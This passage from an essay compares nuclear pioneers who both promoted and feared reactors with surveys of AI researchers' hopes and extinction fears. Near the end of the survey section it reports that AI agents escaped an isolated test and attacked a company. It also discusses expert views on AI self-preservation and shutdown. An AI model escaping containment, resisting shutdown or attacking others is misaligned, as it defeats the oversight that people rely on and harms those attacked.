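Weinberg had enormous hopes for nuclear power. In *Alvin Martin Weinberg*, Zucker (2007) describes his plans to desalt seawater, farm arid land and build complexes in India that would supply water to farms and electricity to factories. The fuel would come from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn and need about a sixtieth as much uranium as ordinary reactors. Weinberg thought that with breeders the world would never run out of fuel.

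Weinberg explained his "Faustian bargain" in a 1971 lecture, which *Science* published in 1972 as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy". Nuclear engineers offered society an almost inexhaustible source of energy that hardly polluted if people handled it properly. In return, they demanded "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that society was not used to. Operators had to be vigilant because a small lapse could start a serious accident. The institutions had to last because a reactor and its waste stay dangerous even if the company that owns them goes bankrupt. Weinberg compared the people who would look after them to the "military priesthood" that guards nuclear weapons. His colleague Irving Spiewak says in *Preface* that people have often misused the phrase "Faustian bargain". Wadsworth (2008), for example, connects it with the dangers of nuclear weapons in *Memorial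 Tributes*, but Weinberg was talking about power stations.

The bargain gets harder to keep as the number of reactors grows. Weinberg, in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, started from an official study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen thought he could be wrong by a factor of ten. The American target for breeders was one in a million. These are the average times between meltdowns that each figure implies:

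| Yearly chance per reactor | 100 reactors | 1,000 reactors | 10,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (Rasmussen's upper limit) | 20 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 20,000 (Rasmussen's estimate) | 200 years | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (the breeder target) | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |

A company with one reactor could accept a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown each year. But Weinberg thought the world might one day have 10,000 reactors, and he doubted that the public would tolerate a meltdown every two years, even if it hurt few people. He admitted that this made his plan seem close to absurd. He was right to worry about the estimate. Since he wrote, five large power reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years,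 which is five times Rasmussen's estimate but within Rasmussen's margin of error.

Weinberg wanted to confine reactors to about 100 isolated sites covering 5,000 square miles of the United States. Specialised companies with better-paid staff would run them. In 1979 the pilot of a transatlantic jumbo jet earned about $100,000 a year and the superintendent of a nuclear plant $40,000, though both were responsible for many lives. He also wanted something like wartime security at the sites, and accepted that this would "buy order at the expense of freedom" for the roughly 200,000 people who operated the plants. Opponents could fairly ask whether a free country should want an energy source that needs such security.

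He thought waste was a lesser problem. The most dangerous waste from one reactor filled only two cubic metres a year, and after about 1,000 years it would be no more hazardous than the uranium it came from. Natural chain reactions had run underground in Gabon nearly two billion years earlier, and almost all the plutonium they produced had stayed in place. This is good evidence that rock in the right spot can hold waste, but weaker evidence that people will choose such a spot and leave it alone for 1,000 years, which is longer than most governments have lasted.

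Weinberg compared the dangers of nuclear power with the alternatives. Coal mining killed workers, and burning coal might double the carbon dioxide in the air by 2050, which most climatologists expected to warm the planet by about 2°C. He wanted to push solar power as hard as possible, though he expected it to be expensive and unreliable. He couldn't say how much extra people should pay for solar power to avoid the dangers of reactors. Although he had promoted nuclear power all his life, he conceded that reactors might become too expensive to compete if they were made safe enough.

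### What the warnings cost him

According to Hargraves, Weinberg founded the journal *Nuclear Safety* at Oak Ridge in 1959 and assigned a hundred scientists and engineers to safety research. As companies built larger reactors, his staff warned that if cooling failed, the leftover heat might break through the metal around the fuel, the steel vessel and the outer containment building.

These warnings brought Weinberg into conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which funded the laboratory, and with Chet Holifield, who chaired the powerful congressional committee on atomic energy. Weinberg recalled Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him "to leave nuclear energy". In 1972 Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, told Weinberg it was replacing him.

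Zucker, a colleague of Weinberg's, says the safety warnings cost Weinberg his job. They were probably the main reason but not the only one. Holifield was also angry that Weinberg was working with two senators to create an environmental laboratory at Oak Ridge, and the AEC was losing interest in liquid-fuel reactors. Self-interest doesn't easily explain Weinberg's criticism of water-cooled reactors. It may have helped the case for his own design, but he kept it up when it was clearly hurting him, and he also held a patent on the first water-cooled reactor of this type.

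He could also complain about too much safety. The Scientist reports that, while still director, he said public discussion of an unlikely accident makes it seem more plausible than anyone intended, so engineers add "safety system after safety system". He then praised the open debate that led to this.

After Oak Ridge, Weinberg spent a year as a federal energy official, proposed a national solar research institute and founded a centre that studied energy and climate. He never stopped promoting reactors. In *New Life for Nuclear Power*, which he published in 2003 at 88, he still expected engineers to develop inherently safe designs.

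### Teller and the "Committee for Reactor Prevention"

Edward Teller, a physicist who pressed for the hydrogen bomb throughout the 1940s, also helped begin reactor regulation. From 1947 he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's Reactor Safeguard Committee, which reviewed the safety of planned reactors.

In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), Teller explained that engineers usually learn from their mistakes, but a mistake with a reactor could be too serious for that approach. His committee therefore asked designers to imagine the worst accident their reactor could have and to show how they would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one, and if it succeeded, the designers had to do more work.

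In 1950 the committee also proposed a rule for the minimum distance between homes and a reactor. The distance in miles was one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern power station produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the rule would bar anyone from living within 17 miles of it, an area of more than 900 square miles. The exclusion zones that Weinberg described in 1979 usually extended about half a mile.

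The distance rule would have kept nuclear power away from most of its customers. Some of Teller's friends called his group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". Industry avoided the need for so much distance by enclosing reactors in strong buildings that would hold in the radioactivity, beginning with a huge steel sphere that General Electric designed for a site in New York state. These buildings did make reactors safer, and the one at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactivity. But people living nearby now depended on a single structure for the protection that 17 miles of empty land would have given them.

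Teller supported nuclear power for the rest of his life and often argued that reactors belonged underground. In his last paper, published after his death in 2003, he and Ralph Moir proposed a buried reactor using molten salt, the technology Weinberg had favoured.

Teller was much less cautious about weapons than about reactors. In 1958 he argued that worldwide fallout from bomb tests was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. After Three Mile Island, he campaigned so hard against critics of nuclear power that he had a heart attack, and then appeared in a newspaper advertisement as the accident's only victim. Dresser Industries, which paid for the advertisement, had made the valve that stuck open in the accident. Teller's early work shows that he took reactor accidents seriously. His later campaigning suggests he worried less about them once he trusted the engineering, or perhaps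 once the people raising the alarm were his political opponents.

### Lilienthal's change of mind

David Lilienthal was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. In 1946 he and Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, produced a plan for the international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Individual countries could run safe facilities, such as power reactors using "denatured" fuel, whose mix of isotopes kept it from exploding.

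Lilienthal hoped to separate peaceful uses of atomic energy from weapons through engineering as well as law. Weinberg later called this a technological fix, and noted that a committee of experts had warned that denaturing, which is meant to make nuclear fuel unusable in bombs, would not be foolproof. Denaturing works for uranium until someone enriches the fuel again, but it works poorly for plutonium. The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States proposed to the United Nations, so nobody tried it.

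Lilienthal promoted nuclear power as the first chairman of the AEC, but by 1963 he had turned against the way the country was developing it. When a utility proposed a large reactor in Queens, New York City, he told Congress that he would not dream of living in the borough if the company built it. In *Change, Hope, and the Bomb*, published the same year, he wrote that he and his colleagues had been convinced that a discovery that produced such a terrible weapon must also have an important peaceful use. He now thought this conviction had led the government to push reactors before anyone needed them.

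Lilienthal never concluded that the world should abandon nuclear energy. In his last book, *Atomic Energy: A New Start* (1980), he called for safer kinds of reactor. He combined support with concern in 1946 and again in 1980, but in between he also lowered his estimate of the benefits, so the combination was not steady throughout his career.

### Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov designed hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union and believed the world was safer if both sides had them. In the late 1950s, while still working on weapons, he calculated how many people the fallout from tests would kill. He assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and arrived at about 10,000 deaths per megaton, many of them thousands of years in the future. Teller relied on the same physics when he made his comparison with an ounce of fat. A tiny risk to each person becomes a large number of deaths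 if enough people share it, and Sakharov thought those deaths counted even though nobody could identify the victims.

In 1961 Andrei Sakharov sent the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a note opposing new tests, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The next year Sakharov failed to stop a test he considered a pointless duplicate. He supported the 1963 treaty that moved tests underground. He lost his weapons clearance in 1968 after his essay on disarmament and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975.

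Sakharov nevertheless argued in *Nuclear Energy and the Freedom of the West* (1978) that Western countries needed nuclear power so that they would not depend on other governments for fuel. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, he still thought humanity could not do without reactors, but he wanted them deep enough underground to contain even the worst accident. Like Teller, he responded to the danger by proposing a different location for reactors. By then he was a dissident whom the Soviet state had punished for years, so it is hard to see what he gained by defending its reactors.

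### Von Neumann's lions and lambs

The mathematician John von Neumann thought it was hopeless to try to sort good technology from bad. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) argued that people had always coped with more powerful technology by spreading it over more territory, but its effects were now as large as the planet. For the explosives of 1980, he wrote, "the globe is dangerously small". The essay also covers automation and deliberate control of the climate, which he thought might entangle countries' affairs even more than nuclear war had threatened to.

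Von Neumann gave two reasons why banning the dangerous parts would fail. The sciences depend on each other so closely that, in the long run, a ban would have to stop all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques are also so similar that, he wrote, "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nuclear power, which he called the most significant event affecting energy, is a good example, since reactors make plutonium. He expected no general solution and thought the best people could do was make "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which would take patience, flexibility and intelligence.

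Von Neumann had plenty of experience with nuclear weapons. He helped design the explosives that compressed the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, sat on the committee that chose targets in Japan, did calculations for the hydrogen bomb and chaired the panel that urged America to build long-range nuclear missiles. When the essay appeared, he was one of the Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners. After his death in 1957, *Life* magazine reported that he had favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could attack America, a position that fear of nuclear catastrophe can lead someone to take.

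His claim about lions and lambs was convenient for him, because it implied that he could not have prevented the danger by refusing to work on weapons. It is also too strong. Governments have stopped testing bombs in the air without giving up nuclear physics, and most countries with power reactors have never built a bomb. Partial separation can still save lives. But he was right that separation could never be perfect, as the problem with denatured plutonium shows. He was also right to treat the danger as one that people would have to manage indefinitely, which is much the same as what Weinberg asked of society.

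### Did hope make the bomb easier to live with?

Two historians have a less flattering explanation for this enthusiasm. Paul Boyer, in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), described how Americans began to imagine atomic cars and cures for cancer soon after Hiroshima. He argued that these hopes relieved people's fear of the bomb and, in some cases, their guilt about it. Spencer Weart, in *Nuclear Fear* (1988), traced the hopes and fears to older stories about alchemists, mysterious rays and the end of the world. An article published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, also connects them to such stories and adds that propagandists found the images useful.

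President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech combined a warning about nuclear weapons with a proposal for peaceful uses of nuclear technology. His advisers had planned to tell Americans frankly how destructive the new weapons were, but the drafts were so grim that he wanted to add some hope. On 8 December 1953, he told the United Nations about the growing power of the American arsenal. He then proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming. During his presidency, the American stockpile grew from around a thousand warheads to around twenty thousand.

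The hopeful message spread widely. A 1959 newspaper cartoon, reproduced in Weinberg's essay, had a caption about hope for a brighter world growing out of the bomb's devastation. At the same time, scientists were warning about leukaemia and genetic damage, and radioactive strontium was turning up in wheat and milk. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), Boyer listed the promise of peaceful atomic energy among the reasons Americans stopped protesting against nuclear weapons after 1963.

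None of this proves that Eisenhower was insincere, since a government can hope for peace and use the same policy to calm its citizens. His proposal led to the creation of the IAEA, whose inspectors still check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. But the programme also spread knowledge that could help other countries build a bomb. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

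Knowing when a person's hope for nuclear power began would help us tell whether they were weighing its benefits or looking for comfort. Weinberg wrote his note about power reactors eleven months before Hiroshima, so guilt about the bombing can't have inspired it, though guilt may have made the idea more precious to him later. We could also compare bomb scientists with engineers who had nothing to feel guilty about. France and South Korea built reactors in the 1970s because they were short of oil and coal. If their engineers were just as hopeful, people didn't need to feel guilty to have that hope.

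The most useful evidence is how advocates responded to accidents. Those who were weighing the risks should have changed their plans when an accident showed that the odds were worse than they had thought, while those who needed to stay hopeful about the technology would have explained the accident away. Weinberg did some of both after Three Mile Island. He raised his estimate of the risk and proposed six reforms, but he also blamed television for much of the public's fear. Sakharov changed his mind about where to put reactors after Chernobyl.

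Lilienthal's admission that he had felt there must be a peaceful use for nuclear energy is the strongest direct evidence for the historians' view. Weart writes in *Our Nuclear Future* that Lilienthal's later ideas impressed him more than anything else he had read on nuclear affairs. But by 1963 Lilienthal was a critic of the programme, and people who change their minds often describe their old beliefs as wishful thinking. Even if he remembered correctly, we can't judge from his motive whether reactors are worth building. Likewise, if ancient stories about doom explain some of the fear of reactors, that doesn't make reactors safe.

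### One agency with two jobs

The same conflict existed within the government. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to develop weapons and study peaceful uses of the atom. In 1952 the AEC received $753 million, of which less than a tenth went to developing reactors. The year after Eisenhower's speech, Congress let private companies own nuclear power stations and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to license its plants. In 1957 the government agreed to insure the companies against damage claims.

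The AEC didn't approve everything. Weinberg says the company that wanted a reactor in Queens withdrew its application when it became clear that the AEC would never license one there. But staff who found a serious danger had to report it to an agency that also wanted to promote the technology. Weinberg argued for separating regulation from promotion. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moved research to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

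The AEC still did some honest work on safety. According to Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in a review of this history for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the agency commissioned Rasmussen's study partly to restore public confidence. The study had gaps, and the NRC had moved away from it by early 1979, shortly before the Three Mile Island accident. Weinberg thought the study had not foreseen the particular chain of closed valves and human mistakes that occurred there, but Guerra and Khlaaf say it had listed that general type of accident as one of the most probable. After the accident, regulators went back to Rasmussen's methods and paid more attention to how people behave in control rooms. The accident also showed that an independent regulator can miss problems, since the NRC had been in charge for four years by then.

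Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf worry that the United States is undoing the separation. AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra electricity by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. In February 2025 the White House placed the NRC and other independent agencies under closer supervision. In May it ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. Sakharov had used that assumption to count the victims of fallout, while Weinberg suspected that it exaggerated the danger of small doses. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that low doses are hard to study, but say that international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the assumption because less evidence supports the alternatives.

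They also object to using AI language models to write licensing documents, because engineers are supposed to learn why a plant is safe by working through the argument themselves. This objection is persuasive for the safety analysis, but much less so for routine paperwork.

Guerra and Khlaaf support nuclear power less enthusiastically than Weinberg did. They value it because it could help countries stop burning fossil fuels, but they doubt that its risks are justified if the electricity goes to AI companies instead of the public. They also warn that an accident at a rushed plant could destroy public trust and, with it, nuclear power's chance of helping the climate. Supporters of faster licensing can reply that delay also harms people, because coal and gas plants keep running in the meantime. Weinberg made the same case against fossil fuels, but he also thought the nuclear industry would not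 survive many more accidents like Three Mile Island. So a supporter of nuclear power can want faster approval for a design with a long safety record and still oppose an 18-month limit on the review of a reactor that nobody has built before.

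## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach people who never sign a petition or give a lecture, so they are better than the nuclear biographies for judging how common it is to both support a technology and fear it. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers, and the largest published survey asked each person about both good and bad outcomes.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The journal version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, came out in October 2025. Several members of the team work for AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI.

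They asked everyone to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is close to superintelligence, though a machine only slightly better than people would also qualify. Then came the main question: "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity in the long run? Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes:

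- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example
- good on balance
- more or less neutral
- bad on balance
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

Each person therefore stated their hopes and fears about the same machines at the same time.

### Hopes and fears in the same person

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They made up about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33). Across the whole survey, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so about a quarter of all respondents gave that chance and were not net optimists.

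| Group | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| Net optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5% | 33% |
| Net optimists who gave them less than 5% | 35% |
| Everyone else who gave them at least 5% | 25% |
| Everyone else who gave them less than 5% | 7% |

"Everyone else" means net pessimists and people who thought good and bad outcomes equally likely. The shares come from rounded percentages, so they could be off by about a percentage point.

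Of the 58 researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 33 were net optimists. Among the net pessimists, 59% thought an extremely good outcome was at least 5% likely.

AI Impacts wrote in its summary that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". That is true if any probability above zero counts, because 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremes. But that 64% would include someone who gave only 1% to each, which is too low to count as high hopes. With a threshold of 5%, the combination is common among AI researchers but not the norm, since the group of optimists with little fear is slightly larger than the group with both.

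### What a probability leaves out

Supporting a technology includes expecting a net benefit from it, which a net optimist may not do. Suppose a researcher gives 60% to a good outcome, 20% to a neutral one and 20% to extinction. She is a net optimist because she thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. But if the world without the machines is worth 1, a good outcome 1.25, a neutral one 1 and extinction 0, the expected value of building them is 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.95. That is less than 1, so by her own estimates the machines aren't worth the risk.

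The respondents all work on AI in some sense, but that doesn't show whether they want machines that outperform people at everything. Many of them may never have considered the question. Only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social impact of AI smarter than humans.

Researchers' concern about extinction can differ from the probability they assign to it. One could put it at 10% and believe that nobody can do anything about it, while another could put it at 1% and want an international treaty. Their answers about safety research are a better indication of concern. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise research that mainly aims to reduce AI's risks, and 70% wanted it to have a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

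Since 68% of respondents were net optimists and 70% wanted more safety research, at least 38% must have held both views. Many questions went only to a random part of the sample, so this figure assumes that the people asked about safety research were typical. The overlap is the survey's best evidence that many people combine hope with concern, but it is imperfect, since someone who worries only about biased hiring software could also want more safety research.

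Researchers can also think a danger is important without thinking they should work on it. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about a problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those asked, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

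### How fast they want AI to progress

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what speed of global AI progress over the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic ...". In 2023, 5% chose much slower progress, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster.

They also told respondents to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally", which removes the argument that a more careless rival would get ahead. A researcher who chose faster progress therefore needed another reason, such as the lives that better medicine might save. The question did not ask about policy, so someone could feel safer with slower progress and still oppose every law that might bring it about.

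Everyone in the survey got the question about good and bad outcomes, so the anonymised answers that Grace and colleagues put online should show how each person's fears go with their preferred pace. Their paper reports the two questions separately, but we can get a minimum from the totals. In 2023, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, and only 35% wanted slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted to slow down came from the more fearful group, that leaves 23% of respondents who saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and didn't want AI to slow down. (This again assumes that those who got the pace question were typical.)

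We can't tell from the totals how many fearful researchers wanted AI to speed up. The number could be zero, because the 39% who chose faster progress could all be among the 42% who gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. It could also be more than a third of the sample. Finding the actual number would require comparing each researcher's answers to the two questions.

### Surveys since 2023

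AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, under the heading *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

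The median researcher in 2024 gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. A small shift in opinion can double the median in this way because many people answer this kind of question with 5% or 10%. Across the survey's three questions about extinction, the share of answers at 10% or higher rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Some respondents gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 18%, and 26% put the risk at 25% or more.

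Their preferred pace changed slightly as well.

| Preferred pace of AI progress | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%, and 72% wanted more safety research. But Portfolio also reports that researchers worried more about other dangers than about AI escaping human control. Eighty-three percent said false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% and 43% said so about two scenarios in which a powerful AI system has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe. Portfolio also mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in response to an open-ended question. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about fake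 videos, because those already exist.

These results were 21 months old when they appeared, and researchers may have changed their minds since 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of an isolated test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack intensified the debate about risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

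In a small, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI to have a fairly good or very good effect on humanity in the long run, and 29% expected a bad one. 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. At least 12% of the sample must therefore have expected a good effect and also found the danger plausible. That is only about a dozen people, and "somewhat plausible" could mean almost any probability.

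Almost 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half wanted to slow or stop that development. These figures are higher than the 34% who preferred slower progress in 2024, but they concern only the most advanced systems, and a poll of 103 people can easily be ten points off.

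Other surveys have found different levels of optimism among people in the field. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that only 33% of people who work with AI had a favourable view of its long-term impact. There was no specific area, such as medicine or the economy, in which most of them expected AI to do more good than harm. They were still more hopeful than the general public on almost every question.

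Tech Brew (2025), by contrast, describes a survey interpreted as showing that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to AI are the least certain about it. This doesn't have to conflict with the other results, because a person can be hopeful and very unsure. But it suggests that the 68% figure from 2023 depends partly on the question. That survey counted anyone who leaned even slightly towards good outcomes as a net optimist, whereas a multiple-choice question may let the same person pick a neutral answer.

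### Why researchers disagree about the danger

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field investigated why some experts think an AI catastrophe is almost certain and others think it is almost impossible. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers. He asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

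Their answers formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool with no goals of its own that we can switch off if it misbehaves. They tended to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and to want AGI soon. Others expected advanced AI systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and tended to want more caution. Field asked respondents to rate the claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.4 among people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among people who never wanted AGI.

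This is compatible with the 2023 survey, where hope and fear often went together, because Field asked about speed and the earlier survey asked about outcomes. Even people who expect a good result have a reason to want AI later if they think waiting would reduce the danger. So we should expect fear to be more closely linked to a preference for slower progress than to pessimism about the likely result. Field's clusters are also only tendencies, and some people will hold a mix of the two views.

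In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because people can exaggerate a real danger. In the larger 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

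The least concerned people in Field's survey also knew the least about AI safety. One basic concept in the field is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of all his respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That might help, but concern could also lead to knowledge, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers he surveyed came from an AI safety fellowship, so they were bound to know the terms.

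*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, 99% of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. Such a panel is useful for deciding which risks to deal with first, but it can't show how many AI researchers are worried, because its members specialise in AI risk.

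Experts who agree about a risk may still disagree about who should deal with it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides responsibility into who ought to take the lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. This helps explain how a researcher can be concerned and carry on as before. She may think that governments ought to act, or that only the companies with the largest models can, though this is a weaker excuse if her own work contributes to the danger.

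### How far to trust the numbers

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the 2023 survey, and those already alarmed may have been more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and both also fund work on reducing AI risk.

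Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by paying participants and saying little about the survey's content in the invitation. They also compared groups of researchers and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Since so few respondents had thought extensively about the subject, activists are unlikely to have filled the sample. These are good precautions, but they can't rule out the problem completely, because nobody knows what the other 85% think. Whatever the non-respondents believe, the combination exists on a large scale, since a third of the sample, nearly 900 people, gave those answers.

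The wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. In 2023, researchers asked to name a year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away. The answers of researchers asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi objects that this makes no sense because machines that beat people at every task could do every job. He would keep the earlier date and ignore the later one. Grace and colleagues admit that they can't explain the gap.

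AI Impacts thinks the answers about extinction are steadier. Its *FAQ* explains that everyone who finished the survey was asked two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is reassuring about small changes in wording, but all four versions asked for a percentage, so they could share a flaw.

These estimates may be too high because some people write 5% to mean "unlikely, but not zero", even if they think the true chance is one in a thousand. In another study, which Grace and colleagues cite, ordinary people gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of the odds of very rare events. Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers are more used to numbers. They also found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities,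 whereas we'd expect lower ones if inexperience were inflating the answers. That is a fair point, although people who find the danger frightening are also more likely to think about it.

The difference matters for the third of respondents who were net optimists and gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If many of them meant one in a thousand, they may not have been concerned. Larger answers are harder to explain this way. In 2023, 38% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and few people would write 10% or 25% to mean "practically never".

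Some critics object that these surveys treat AI researchers as expert forecasters, when knowing how to train a model is different from knowing how governments, companies and armies will use it. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant doubted that such a broad group could all be experts, and another replied that the paper never claimed its respondents were experts on risk. The paper says that researchers may lack forecasting skill and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide. It also cites a 2022 study in which forecasters with strong track records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%.

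This objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how dangerous AI is. It matters much less to the question of whether people can both hope for a technology and fear it, because people whose forecasts are badly wrong still hold the beliefs they report.

Who answered the surveys matters more, because critics mostly question the sincerity of people at the companies that build the most powerful models. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably included too few of these people because their companies now publish less of their research. Only nine of the experts in the Delphi study worked at such a company.

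## Public opinion and experiments on judging risk and benefit

Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were hopeful about AI but still saw a real chance of disaster. Most people know much less about AI or nuclear power, and psychologists have found that people often judge unfamiliar technologies by how they feel about them. Those who like a technology tend to think it useful and safe, while those who dislike it tend to think it useless and dangerous. If people judged technologies only by these feelings, hardly anyone would see both large benefits and large dangers in the same one.

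### When liking something makes it seem safer

In the 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to rate the risks and benefits of activities and technologies. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* (Sleboda and Lagerkvist, 2021) reports that people rated motorcycles and nuclear power as very risky and not very beneficial, and antibiotics and vaccinations as beneficial and fairly safe. This is odd, because people usually abandon a dangerous technology that does no good, so we might expect the riskiest technologies still in use to be some of the most useful.

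In 1994, Alhakami and Slovic found that this inverse relation was linked to how good or bad people felt about each item. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues later called the explanation the "affect heuristic", meaning that people judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling. They tested the idea in 2000 with two experiments, which Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*.

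In one experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people new information about a technology. People who had read something favourable judged the technology more beneficial and also less risky. In the other experiment, they made people answer quickly, and the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit became stronger, as we'd expect if people rely on feelings when they have no time to think.

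The first result could come from a reasonable inference. Someone who learns that a technology is very useful might infer that many countries use it and that it therefore can't be very dangerous. This explains the effect of time pressure less well, because people in a hurry have less time to make inferences.

Skagerlund and colleagues wanted to know whether people in the earlier studies had contrasted risk and benefit only because they rated them side by side. They asked 602 Swedes aged 19 to 35 to rate 64 activities, from skydiving to playing chess, on a scale from 1 to 7. One group rated only the risks, another rated only the benefits, and a third rated both. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relation, and 0 no relation. The correlation between the activities' average risk and average benefit ratings was −0.85 in the group that rated both, and −0.86 when the two sets of ratings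 came from separate groups.

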